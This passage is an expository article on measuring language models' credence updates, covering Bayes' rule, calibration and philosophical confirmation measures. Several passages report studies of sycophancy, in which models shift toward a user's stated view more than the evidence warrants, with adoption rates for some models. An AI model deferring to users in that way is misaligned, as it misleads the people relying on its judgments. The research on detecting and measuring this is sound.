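# Measuring how much language models update on evidence

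## Beliefs, evidence and updates in language models

A language model will give a probability for almost any claim, and the probability shifts with the text in front of it. Suppose a user asks how likely it is that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the model answers 50%. The user then says that it did, without giving a reason, and asks again. This time the model answers 80%. The probability rose by thirty percentage points, and the odds quadrupled. Which of two models moved further can depend on which of these measures is used. Whether the model moved too far depends on how strong the user's remark was as evidence, and the example so far gives no way to determine that.

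These two problems arise in studies of flattery, argument and forecasting in language models. Most of the tools for handling them come from probability theory and from confirmation theory, the philosophical study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

### What counts as a belief

Much of this work uses "belief" in a modest sense. In *BASIL*, a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) take the term from behavioural economics, where a belief is a probability estimate about some state of the world. For a language model, the estimate is whatever number a prompt elicits. They assume nothing about the model's internal states. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after hearing only the user's opinion, they count that as a change in its "behavioral commitments".

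A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. For a language model, it is the probability measured by a stated procedure. The procedure matters because asking the model for a percentage and reading the probabilities of its output tokens can give different numbers.

Keeling and Street (2024), however, argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who ascribe confidence to a model usually mean it literally. Part of their evidence is that those scientists say they want honest models, whose reports match their actual confidence, rather than models that merely imitate a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that current techniques might fail to track credences even if they exist. The behavioural reading avoids this worry by treating the confidence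 figure as only an output, but the figure may then have no bearing on anything else the model does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this. They gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case drives all sixteen answers, and checked whether that number, estimated from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of other answers.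 For weak models, it was a much poorer summary. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that models believe anything. The results are still a decent reason to treat a strong model's stated probability as a guide to its other answers about the same case.

A language model's stated probabilities can change without new evidence. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to sample. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that the user caused a change, and a study needs repeated runs to show that.

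### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the credence before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the credence afterwards: 0.50 and 0.80 for the bridge. The likelihood, despite its everyday meaning, is the probability of the *evidence*, on the assumption that the hypothesis is true or on the assumption that it is false. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is the probability of both together divided by the probability of E, which comes to

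P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

The same holds for the negation of H:

P(not-H|E) = P(not-H) × P(E|not-H) / P(E).

Divide the upper line by the lower one and P(E) cancels, which is convenient, because nobody has to work out how likely the user was to make that remark in general. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so the left-hand side is the posterior odds and the first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

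The right update in the bridge example depends on how reliable users' remarks about bridges are. The prior of 0.50 means odds of 1. Suppose users make this remark 80% of the time when the bridge opened before 1900 and 20% of the time when it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, the posterior odds are 1 × 4 = 4, and the posterior is 4/5, or 0.80, so the model updated by the right amount. If the figures are instead 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the posterior should be 0.60, so the model's answer of 0.80 is 20 percentage points too high.

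Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim, also called its logit, are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are 0 at a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below. The model's prior log-odds were 0 and a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39, so the posterior log-odds are 1.39. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would add another 1.39 and raise the probability to about 0.94.

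A hypothesis can remain improbable after strong evidence in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with real mortality figures. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% probability of dying during the year. Learning that the person was at least 75 years old raises this to 8.2%, so the person very probably survived. The evidence is still strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, because 57% of those who died were at least 75, compared with under 6% of those who survived.

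Rudolf Carnap called the credibility of a hypothesis given the evidence its *firmness*. Philosophers call the rise or fall in firmness that the evidence produces the evidence's *relevance*, as the entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Only this change is an update. The statistician I. J. Good held that evidence does not confirm a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis less certain, even if the hypothesis remains nearly certain. For example, a model that ends with 0.95 confidence in its user's claim may have started at 0.97, and researchers who record only final answers will mistake its agreement for deference. How to express the change as one number, such as a difference, a ratio or a shift in log-odds, has long been disputed.

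### Sycophancy, persuadability and calibration

Sycophancy is movement toward a user's view beyond what the user's statement warrants as evidence. Researchers disagree about how much such a statement warrants. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines sycophancy causally, as a model giving a different output than it would have if the user had taken a different stance on the same content. On this account, it is rational for a model to revise its answer in response to new evidence or a good argument, but a model that revises only because the user is certain is responding to social pressure. Atwell and colleagues argue instead that a user's opinion is itself evidence, so they compare its effect with that of the same opinion from a third party. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) likewise identifies the fault as giving the user's assertion more weight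 than its support justifies.

An opinion is usually some evidence, even when it is stated without reasons. Its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if people are equally likely to hold it whether it is true or false, which is hard to believe for most questions. An experiment that varies only the user's stance therefore measures the stance's whole effect, including any reasonable part.

Persuadability is how readily an argument, or any other text in the prompt, changes a model's answer or credence. Unlike gullibility, the term doesn't imply that the model updates too much. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as the ability of a context to alter the model's answer. In one of its examples, the prompt tells the model to pretend that the official language of Austria is Tagalog. Few people would call a model gullible for then answering "Tagalog",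 because it was following an instruction.

In other settings, persuadability is desirable up to a point. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) considers models as legal decision-makers. A judge must be open to argument to give the parties a hearing, but should not simply side with the cleverest advocate. Suttle and Lillis drew their fifteen test cases from appeals on which the human judges had split, so there is no agreed right answer for checking how far a model ought to move.

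Calibration is how well credences match the truth. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of models' confidence before and after reasoning, defines it as the condition that predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a model gives 0.8 should turn out true. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology and was introduced in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the form now usual for yes-or-no claims, it is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

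A model that gives a probability of 0.8 to each of five claims, four of which are true, is perfectly calibrated on this small set. Its squared errors are 0.04 four times and 0.64 once, so its Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.16. If it had given 0.99 to all five, its squared error on the false claim would have been 0.98 and its score about 0.20. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whichever claims are true. A model that gave 0.95 to the four true claims and 0.05 to the false one would have a better score, 0.0025, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates true claims from false ones.

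A model can be poorly calibrated and still predict better than chance which problems it will solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 0.5 every time, while answering 0.10 every time would have scored about 0.09. Still, in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one a higher probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

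A model's calibration does not show whether it updates well. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a false claim, then reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Its odds should fall from 9 to 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. A model that makes this update has responded correctly to the evidence, but its forecast is still poor because of its prior.

### Three questions about one update

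A researcher can ask three questions about the credence's move from 0.50 to 0.80: how far it moved, how far it should have moved, and whether the move changed an answer or a decision. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and reporting the result as an answer to another.

The size of an update is a descriptive quantity. Calculating it requires the model's credences before and after it sees the evidence and a measure of the distance between them, but no judgment about how strong the evidence was.

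Shapira and colleagues insist on judging how far the credence *should* have moved only by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported remark is sometimes right. Their results show why a small move is not necessarily a good one. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own and was correct in half the cases. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from either source.

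Whether a change in a model's probability matters depends on where it falls. On a yes-or-no question, a shift from 0.48 to 0.52 reverses the answer, but a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. A flip rate (the share of items on which a model's answer changes after a challenge or argument) therefore includes the small shift but not the large one. Decisions can have different thresholds. In the kidney-disease task, Smolin and Wilder sometimes told the model that missing a case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, which makes testing worthwhile above a probability of 10%. A rise from 0.08 to 0.12 then means the patient should be tested, whereas a patient whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80 should already have been tested.

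All this assumes that a model's decisions are based on the credence it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by eliciting probabilities and decisions separately on medical diagnosis tasks. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, also knowing its decision should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet. For those models, an update of a given size may change the decision under one wording but not under another.

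## The measures and how they rank the same updates differently

In the bridge example, the move from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the probability by 0.30 and quadruples the odds. Dividing the posterior by the prior gives a third figure, 1.6. Philosophers have defended each of these calculations as the right measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and they have proposed several others.

### Differences and ratios of probabilities

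The probability difference is

d = P(H|E) − P(H).

The posterior credence minus the prior credence is 0 when the evidence leaves the credence unchanged, positive when the credence rises and negative when it falls. Its values lie between −1 and 1, but the prior limits them further. For example, a credence of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but fall by as much as 0.95.

The probability ratio is

r = P(H|E) / P(H).

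The ratio r is 1 when the credence doesn't change, and its lowest possible value is 0. Its highest is 1/P(H), because no posterior exceeds 1, so a credence that starts at 0.50 can at most double. The logarithm of r is often more convenient because it is 0 for no change and negative for a fall.

In *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation*, Festa and Cevolani (2017) credit d to Carnap and r to the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921). Carnap also discussed r, calling it the "relevance quotient". By Bayes' rule, r also equals P(E|H)/P(E), the factor by which the probability of the evidence changes if the hypothesis is true. With the earlier figures for users' remarks (80% for old bridges and 20% for newer ones) and a prior of 0.50, the overall probability of the remark is 0.5, so r is again 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

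### The likelihood ratio and the deciban

The log-likelihood ratio is

l = log [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

The measure l compares P(E|H) with P(E|not-H), whereas r compares P(E|H) with the overall probability of the evidence. l is neutral at 0 and ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the prior does not limit how high it can go.

Alan Turing used this quantity to break German ciphers at Bletchley Park in 1940 or 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes the work, in which Good was Turing's main statistical assistant. Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour of" a hypothesis. Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing answered "I suppose so". The codebreakers entered the logarithms on sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing named the base-10 unit the ban and a tenth of it the deciban, by analogy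 with the decibel. A likelihood ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition could detect.

The codebreakers wanted logarithms so that they could add scores instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of telling a fair die from a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds about 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a likelihood ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts about 1 deciban. Two sixes in five throws therefore give a total of about 3 decibans, which roughly doubles the odds of loading, whatever they were before. Someone who began with even odds should now think loading about twice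 as probable as fairness, and someone who began at 1 to 100 should move to about 2 to 100.

### Two other baselines

The measures so far compare the posterior with the prior, or the evidence under one assumption with the evidence under another. A further possibility is to compare the posterior with the credence that the agent would have had if the evidence had turned out false:

s = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E).

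This measure also runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) credits it to the philosopher David Christensen. The philosopher James Joyce lists it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* as a measure of "effective" evidence, meaning how much depends on whether E is true.

Algebraically, s = d/P(not-E), so calculating s requires the probability of the evidence as well as the prior and posterior. With the same likelihoods of 80% and 20% and a prior of 0.50, s is 0.60. If users seldom talk about bridges and the likelihoods are 8% and 2%, the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the posterior is still 0.80, but s drops to 0.32.

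An experiment on a language model can easily seem to measure s when it doesn't. If E is the user's remark "it opened before 1900", then not-E is the absence of that remark, which includes every case in which the user says nothing about the date. Subtracting the model's credence after "it did not open before 1900" from its credence after E therefore gives s only if users always say one or the other.

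Crupi and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, the normalised difference z. It divides d by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

z = d / (1 − P(H)) if the credence rises,

z = d / P(H) if it falls.

The measure z is 1 when the evidence proves the hypothesis, 0 when it makes no difference and −1 when it refutes the hypothesis. An update in probability from 0.50 to 0.80 covers 60% of the distance to certainty, so z is 0.60.

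They derived z by taking seven measures, including d, s and r − 1, and dividing each by the value it would have if the evidence proved the hypothesis. For d, that value is 1 − P(H), which gives d/(1 − P(H)). For r − 1, it is (1 − P(H))/P(H), and since r − 1 is d/P(H), the division gives d/(1 − P(H)) again. All seven measures reduce to this same function, which makes z less arbitrary than it looks. They did the same for falls in probability, using the value each measure has when the evidence refutes the hypothesis.

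The values of z don't cancel when a model makes an update and then reverses it, so adding them up over a conversation with several turns can be misleading. Suppose the user withdraws the remark about the bridge and the model goes back from 0.80 to 0.50. The two values of d are 0.30 and −0.30, which cancel, and so do the two changes in log-odds. But z is 0.60 on the way up and −0.375 on the way down, which gives a net movement of 0.225 even though the model ended where it started.

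### One likelihood ratio at three priors

Suppose three models begin with credences of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 in the same claim. Each receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and follows Bayes' rule exactly. The first model's odds rise from 1/19 to 4/19, which is a probability of 0.174. The third model's odds rise from 19 to 76, which is a probability of 0.987. The values of s in the table assume that the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

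| Prior | Posterior | d | r | l | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 3.48 | 1.386 (6 decibans) | 0.161 | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 1.60 | 1.386 (6 decibans) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.037 | 1.04 | 1.386 (6 decibans) | 0.161 | 0.740 |

The middle model moved furthest by d, the first by r, and the last by z. All three moved equally by l. A study that reported only percentage points would find the middle model eight times as responsive as the last one, although all three treated the evidence identically.

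The pattern follows from the formulas. Write p for the prior. With a likelihood ratio of 4, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 4p/(1 + 3p), and therefore

r = 4/(1 + 3p),

z = 3p/(1 + 3p),

d = 3p(1 − p)/(1 + 3p).

As the prior rises from 0 to 1, r falls from 4 to 1 and z rises from 0 to 0.75. The difference d is close to 0 at both ends and peaks at one third when the prior is one third.

The value of d is low near 0 and 1 because, for small updates, it is approximately p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a prior of 0.50 but only 0.0475 at 0.05 or 0.95, so the same change in log-odds moves the probability about a fifth as far. An update with a likelihood ratio of 4 is too large for this approximation to be accurate. The first model has a higher d than the last because its probability moves toward the middle of the scale, where the same change in log-odds has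 a larger effect on probability, while the last model's probability moves away from the middle.

Joyce points out in *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* (2003) that when the prior changes but the likelihood ratio doesn't, the difference between posterior and prior odds changes in proportion to the prior odds. In the table, the odds rise by about 0.16, 3 and 57. Nobody seems to have proposed the odds difference as a measure of support, perhaps because it varies so much with the prior.

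### Agreement on direction, disagreement on order

All five measures give the same direction of change. If the posterior is higher than the prior, d, l, s and z are positive and r is above 1. If the posterior is lower, d, l, s and z are negative and r is below 1. Festa and Cevolani treat this division into confirmation, neutrality and disconfirmation as the common starting point for any measure of how much evidence raises a probability. A study that tests only whether models tend to move toward their users will therefore record the same direction for each item whichever measure it uses.

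When two pieces of evidence bear on the same hypothesis from the same prior, d, r, l and z all give the higher value to the evidence that leads to the higher posterior, but s does not always do so. With a prior of 0.50, evidence that has a likelihood of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false gives a posterior of 0.80. Evidence with likelihoods of 0.09 and 0.01 gives a posterior of 0.90. The second piece of evidence is rarer and raises the credence further, but its s is about 0.42, compared with 0.60 for the first.

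If researchers compare models only on items where the models start from the same prior, the measures agree on the ranking for each item but can still disagree on the ranking by average. Suppose two models both start at 0.50 on two questions. One moves to 0.80 on both questions, while the other stays at 0.50 on the first and moves to 0.99 on the second. The first model has the larger average d (0.30 against 0.245), but the second has the larger average change in log-odds (2.30 against 1.39).

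Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they always agree about which of two updates is larger, whatever the hypotheses, evidence and priors. The likelihood ratio and its logarithm are ordinally equivalent because taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers. A measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952 is ordinally equivalent to both. It divides P(E|H) − P(E|not-H) by the sum of the two likelihoods, so a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes 0.6, and all values lie between −1 and 1. No two of d, r, l and z are ordinally equivalent, as the table shows.

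In a more extreme case, Crupi and colleagues found four updates that eight measures from the literature rank in eight different orders. The credences rise from 0.02 to 0.32, from 0.15 to 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.70 to 0.98. The largest update by d is the rise from 0.15 to 0.48. The largest by both r and l is the rise from 0.02 to 0.32, but the rise from 0.70 to 0.98 comes last by r and second by l. The order by z is the exact reverse of the order by r. With the probabilities that Crupi and colleagues assign to the evidence, the rise from 0.50 to 0.75 comes first by s and last by d.

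The measures d, r and the likelihood ratio disagree mostly because they differ in whether they express the credence as a probability or as odds, and in whether they subtract or divide. Both differences matter in a medical case from the encyclopedia's supplement. A patient has a headache, muscle aches and fatigue. Among people with those symptoms, about 27% have influenza and 3% have Lyme disease. The patient turns out to have a fever as well, which raises the probability of influenza to 89% and that of Lyme disease to 13%.

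Fever raises the probability of influenza by about 0.62 and that of Lyme disease by about 0.10, so it supports influenza far more strongly when support is measured by subtraction. Division ranks Lyme disease higher, with a ratio of 4.2 against 3.3 for influenza. When the evidence is the same, the ranking by r depends only on how common that evidence is under each hypothesis, and fever is somewhat more common with Lyme disease (90%) than with influenza (70%). The change in odds again favours influenza, with a likelihood ratio of about 21 against 4.6 for Lyme disease, because patients without influenza seldom have a fever, while many patients without Lyme disease have one from influenza.

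The likelihood ratio can also rank updates differently from both d and r. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* discusses a pair of updates that David Glass and Mark McCartney devised. One credence rises from 2/3 to 76/77, and the other from 1/10 to 19/25. The second rise is larger by d (0.66 against 0.32) and by r (7.6 against 1.5), but the first has the higher likelihood ratio (38 against 28.5) because a few percentage points near certainty correspond to a very large change in odds.

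Philosophers call this dependence of a conclusion on the choice of measure the problem of measure sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation notes that various arguments in the philosophy of science depend on a particular measure, sometimes without their proponents realising it. Comparisons between language models can also depend on the measure whenever the models start from different priors.

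### Distances without a sign

Some researchers measure the distance between the whole distribution of answers before and after the evidence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from prior to posterior sums, over all possible answers, the posterior probability times the logarithm of posterior over prior. Good noted that Turing's expected weight of evidence has the same mathematical form and can never be negative. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite even when an answer starts with a probability of 0. Both are useful for questions with many possible answers, but neither shows the direction of the change. A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.80 after the user's remark has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.193, and so does a contrary model that drops to 0.20. If a model's credence varies at random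 between runs, the average of d will tend toward 0, but the average divergence will stay above 0 even if the remark had no effect. A researcher who uses a divergence therefore needs a control condition that shows how far the answers move without the remark, and a separate record of their direction.

### Three readings of the likelihood ratio

For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds equals the log-likelihood ratio or, as Good put it, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Measuring the agent's credences before and after the evidence therefore gives the same result as asking for its likelihoods. This depends on the agent's probabilities being consistent with one another. A language model gives its prior, posterior and likelihoods in answer to separate prompts, and nothing guarantees that the answers are consistent.

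The bridge example can therefore give three different values for the log-odds change. The model's observed change is 1.39. Suppose a researcher also prompts the model to estimate how often users make such a remark, and it outputs 90% for bridges that opened before 1900 and 45% for the rest. The ratio of these likelihoods is 2, with a logarithm of 0.69, and the matching posterior would be 0.67. Finally, suppose the frequencies in records of real conversations are the weaker figures considered earlier, 60% and 40%. The true ratio is then 1.5, with a logarithm of 0.41, and the correct posterior is 0.60.

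The gap between 1.39 and 0.69 is an inconsistency, because the model updated more than its own estimate of users' reliability justifies. The gap between 0.69 and 0.41 is a factual mistake about how reliable users are. Better information about users might correct the factual mistake without fixing the inconsistency. The two errors can also cancel out. If a model overrates its users, with an implied ratio of 4, but updates only as much as a ratio of 1.5 justifies, it will end at the correct 0.60, and checking only its posterior would reveal neither error.

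A study that records only credences before and after the evidence measures the log-odds change. Calling that number the model's likelihood ratio assumes that the model followed Bayes' rule, which is often the question at issue.

A similar gap occurs in other kinds of machine learning, such as speaker verification, where a system judges whether a recording is of a particular person. The system can output a log-likelihood ratio calculated from its statistical model of voices, but if that model is wrong, the ratio will not match the actual strength of the evidence. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) set out the usual standard for such outputs in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*. The log-likelihood ratio of the output must equal the output itself.

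In practice, one collects the cases where the system gave a ratio of 4 and checks whether that output is four times as common when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. With 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, a system that gives 200 of the true claims a ratio of 4 should give the same ratio to 50 of the false ones. The work concerns classifiers, but the same check would apply to likelihood ratios from a language model, given enough claims with known answers. Passing the check does not show that the ratios are informative, because a system that always answers 1 also passes and provides no information.

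The spread of the outputs also provides a partial check on calibration. If calibrated log-likelihood ratios follow a normal distribution when the hypothesis is true, their variance must be twice their mean. Turing had found the same relation while planning the codebreaking work. Normally distributed outputs with a mean of 2 and a variance of 10 on true claims therefore cannot be calibrated, whatever the system's average accuracy.

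Even the true likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence takes some care to define. For a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users, the ratio for a positive result is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. For a remark about a bridge, however, the ratio depends on the speaker, and will be higher among railway historians than among tourists. It also depends on the alternatives to the claim. A bridge that was not built before 1900 could date from any later year, and people are presumably more likely to make the mistake about a bridge from 1905 than about one from 1990. The probability of the remark if the claim is false is an average over those years, weighted by how probable each was. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how the prior probability is spread among the alternatives, though not on the prior probability of the claim itself. Two careful researchers can assign different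 true ratios to the same remark if they weight the later years differently.

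## Arguments for and against each measure in confirmation theory

Many arguments in the philosophy of science conclude that one piece of evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than another does. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, examined seven well-known arguments about Bayesian confirmation and found that all of them depend on the choice of measure. They are incomplete because they omit a premise about which measure is right.

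### An argument that works for d and fails for r

The philosopher Clark Glymour described an awkward case for Bayesians. The Stark effect, a splitting of spectral lines in an electric field, supports quantum mechanics. It also raises the probability of the combined claim that quantum mechanics is true and the president of a certain church is infallible. That sounds wrong, since the Stark effect has nothing to do with the church.

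The rise follows from Bayes' rule. If the theory H implies the observation E, then "H and I", where I is the irrelevant addition, also implies E, so E has a probability of 1 given either claim. Observing E therefore multiplies the probability of each claim by 1/P(E). Bayesians do not have to conclude that E supports I by itself, because they reject the principle that evidence for a claim is evidence for everything the claim implies.

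John Earman argued in 1992 that the result is tolerable as long as E supports the longer claim, "H and I", less than it supports H. Suppose H has a prior of 0.2, E has a probability of 0.4, and I has a probability of 0.1 whatever else is true. Learning E raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of "H and I" from 0.02 to 0.05. Earman's reply works with the difference d, which is 0.30 for H and 0.03 for "H and I", and with the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for H and about 2.6 for "H and I". It fails with the ratio r, which is 2.5 for both.

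Whenever H implies E, d for the longer claim "H and I" is d for H multiplied by P(I|H), while r is 1/P(E) for both claims. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) proposed a version of the argument for evidence that H makes more probable but does not imply, and the measures differ in the same way there.

Fitelson's conclusion in 1999 was tentative. Many of the arguments he examined depended on d. He had compelling reasons to prefer d to r, but had found none in the literature to prefer d to the log-likelihood ratio l. Hawthorne and Fitelson later cited his work as giving strong grounds for l.

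### No measure supports every argument

Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, showed that no measure can support every important argument, so philosophers cannot adopt d on the grounds that it does. He wrote down what each of four prominent arguments requires of a measure and checked nine measures against these requirements.

He also considered the paradox of the ravens. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, yet observing one can slightly raise the probability that all ravens are black. The usual Bayesian reply is that observing a black raven raises it more and so gives more support. This reply requires a measure on which evidence that leads to a higher posterior always gives more support. The measure s (the posterior minus what the credence would be if the evidence were false) does not always meet this requirement.

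Another argument treats confirmation as an extension of deductive logic, so evidence that proves a hypothesis should give it maximal support and evidence that refutes it should give it minimal support. The last argument, from the philosopher Franz Huber, is that scientists who follow well-supported theories will arrive at informative truths instead of trivial ones. Huber measured informativeness by how improbable a hypothesis was before the evidence. His argument requires a measure to give more support to the hypothesis with the clearly lower prior when two hypotheses have almost the same posterior.

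For the five measures compared earlier, the results are as follows.

| Requirement | d | r | l | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant addition weakens support | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An irrelevant addition weakens counter-evidence | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| A higher posterior means more support | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Proof gives maximal support, refutation minimal | no | no | yes | no | yes |
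| At similar posteriors, the claim with the lower prior gains more | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

No measure can pass every test, because the last two requirements contradict each other. Suppose someone draws the seven of spades from a full deck. This proves that the card is black and that it is a spade. If proof always gives maximal support, both hypotheses get equal support. But under Huber's requirement "spade" gets more, because both posteriors are 1 and "spade" had the lower prior (1/4, against 1/2 for "black"). The difference d meets Huber's requirement, with 0.75 for "spade" and 0.50 for "black". The log-likelihood ratio is infinite for both, so it meets the maximal-support requirement instead.

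Someone who wants a single measure can therefore choose d and give up the analogy with deductive logic, or choose l and give up Huber's argument. Joyce instead defends pluralism, the view that different measures are suited to different and equally legitimate questions about evidence. Carnap had earlier described how scientists can carry on a "vehement but futile controversy" because they use one word for several concepts.

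Brössel finds pluralism attractive but thinks its defenders must still show that reasoning about evidence needs at least two measures, and give criteria for excluding the useless ones. This seems fair, because without such criteria a researcher could calculate nine measures and report whichever gave the preferred ranking.

### Symmetry between a claim and its negation

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user's objection lowers it to 0.90. The credence in the wrong answer then rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The ratio r of new credence to old is about 0.95 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong answer. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about −0.05 and 0.69, so the measured size of the update depends on which answer the researcher chose as the hypothesis.

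The other measures don't have this problem. The difference, d, is −0.05 for one answer and 0.05 for the other, and the log-odds change is −0.75 and 0.75. For z, which divides d by the largest change possible in that direction, the values are about −0.053 and 0.053. s is also symmetric.

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, argue for hypothesis symmetry, which means that evidence should support a claim exactly as much as it counts against the claim's negation. They reason that there is "only so much credence to pass around", so whatever credence the claim gains, its negation must lose. They admit that this argument isn't definitive. It also somewhat favors d, because the amount that passes from one side to the other is a difference in probability. For a yes-or-no question put to a language model, there is a simpler reason to want symmetry. Whether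 we record the credence in "yes" or in "no" is arbitrary, so it should not affect the size of the measured update.

They also looked for symmetries that a good measure should *lack*. Drawing the seven of spades proves that the card is black. Learning only that the card is not the seven of spades barely lowers the probability that it is black, from 1/2 to 25/51. The values of d in the two cases are 0.50 and about −0.01, which seems right. The values of s are 0.51 and −0.51, because s compares the same two probabilities each time and only reverses the order. Equal magnitudes are hard to accept if s is supposed to measure how much someone learned.

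The ratio r has a different unwanted symmetry, because it is always the same for H given E as for E given H. Learning that a card is the seven of spades raises the probability that it is black from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is black raises the probability that it is the seven of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. So r is 2 in both directions, even though the first fact makes the colour certain and the second leaves 26 possible cards. Of the five measures that Eells and Fitelson tested, only d and l passed all of these checks. The five included Carnap's relevance measure but not z, which came five years later.

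### Evidence that settles the question

The entailment test in the table is a more serious problem for d than it may appear, as Crupi and colleagues show with a fair die. Suppose someone learns that the die landed on two, which proves that it did not land on one. The probability of "not one" rises from 5/6 to 1, so d is 1/6. If they instead learn that the die landed on one or two, the probability of "one" rises from 1/6 to 1/2, so d is 1/3. The value of d is twice as large in the second case, even though only the evidence in the first case proves its hypothesis.

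The ratio r has the same fault here, since it is 1.2 for the proof and 3 for the inconclusive evidence. It passes half of the entailment test because a refuted hypothesis always has an r of 0, the lowest possible value. For l, the proof is infinitely strong and the inconclusive evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. The value of z is 1 for the proof and 0.4 for the inconclusive evidence.

Whether this is an objection to d depends on what "support" means. If it means how far the probability rose, then proof of something already nearly certain should count for little. Roche makes this point against l. Suppose evidence proves two hypotheses, one with a prior of 0.01 and the other with a prior of 0.99. Anyone interested in the absolute distance between prior and posterior will want the rise from 0.01 to count for more, but the likelihood ratio is infinite in both cases.

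### Adding up independent evidence

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once it is settled whether H is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols,

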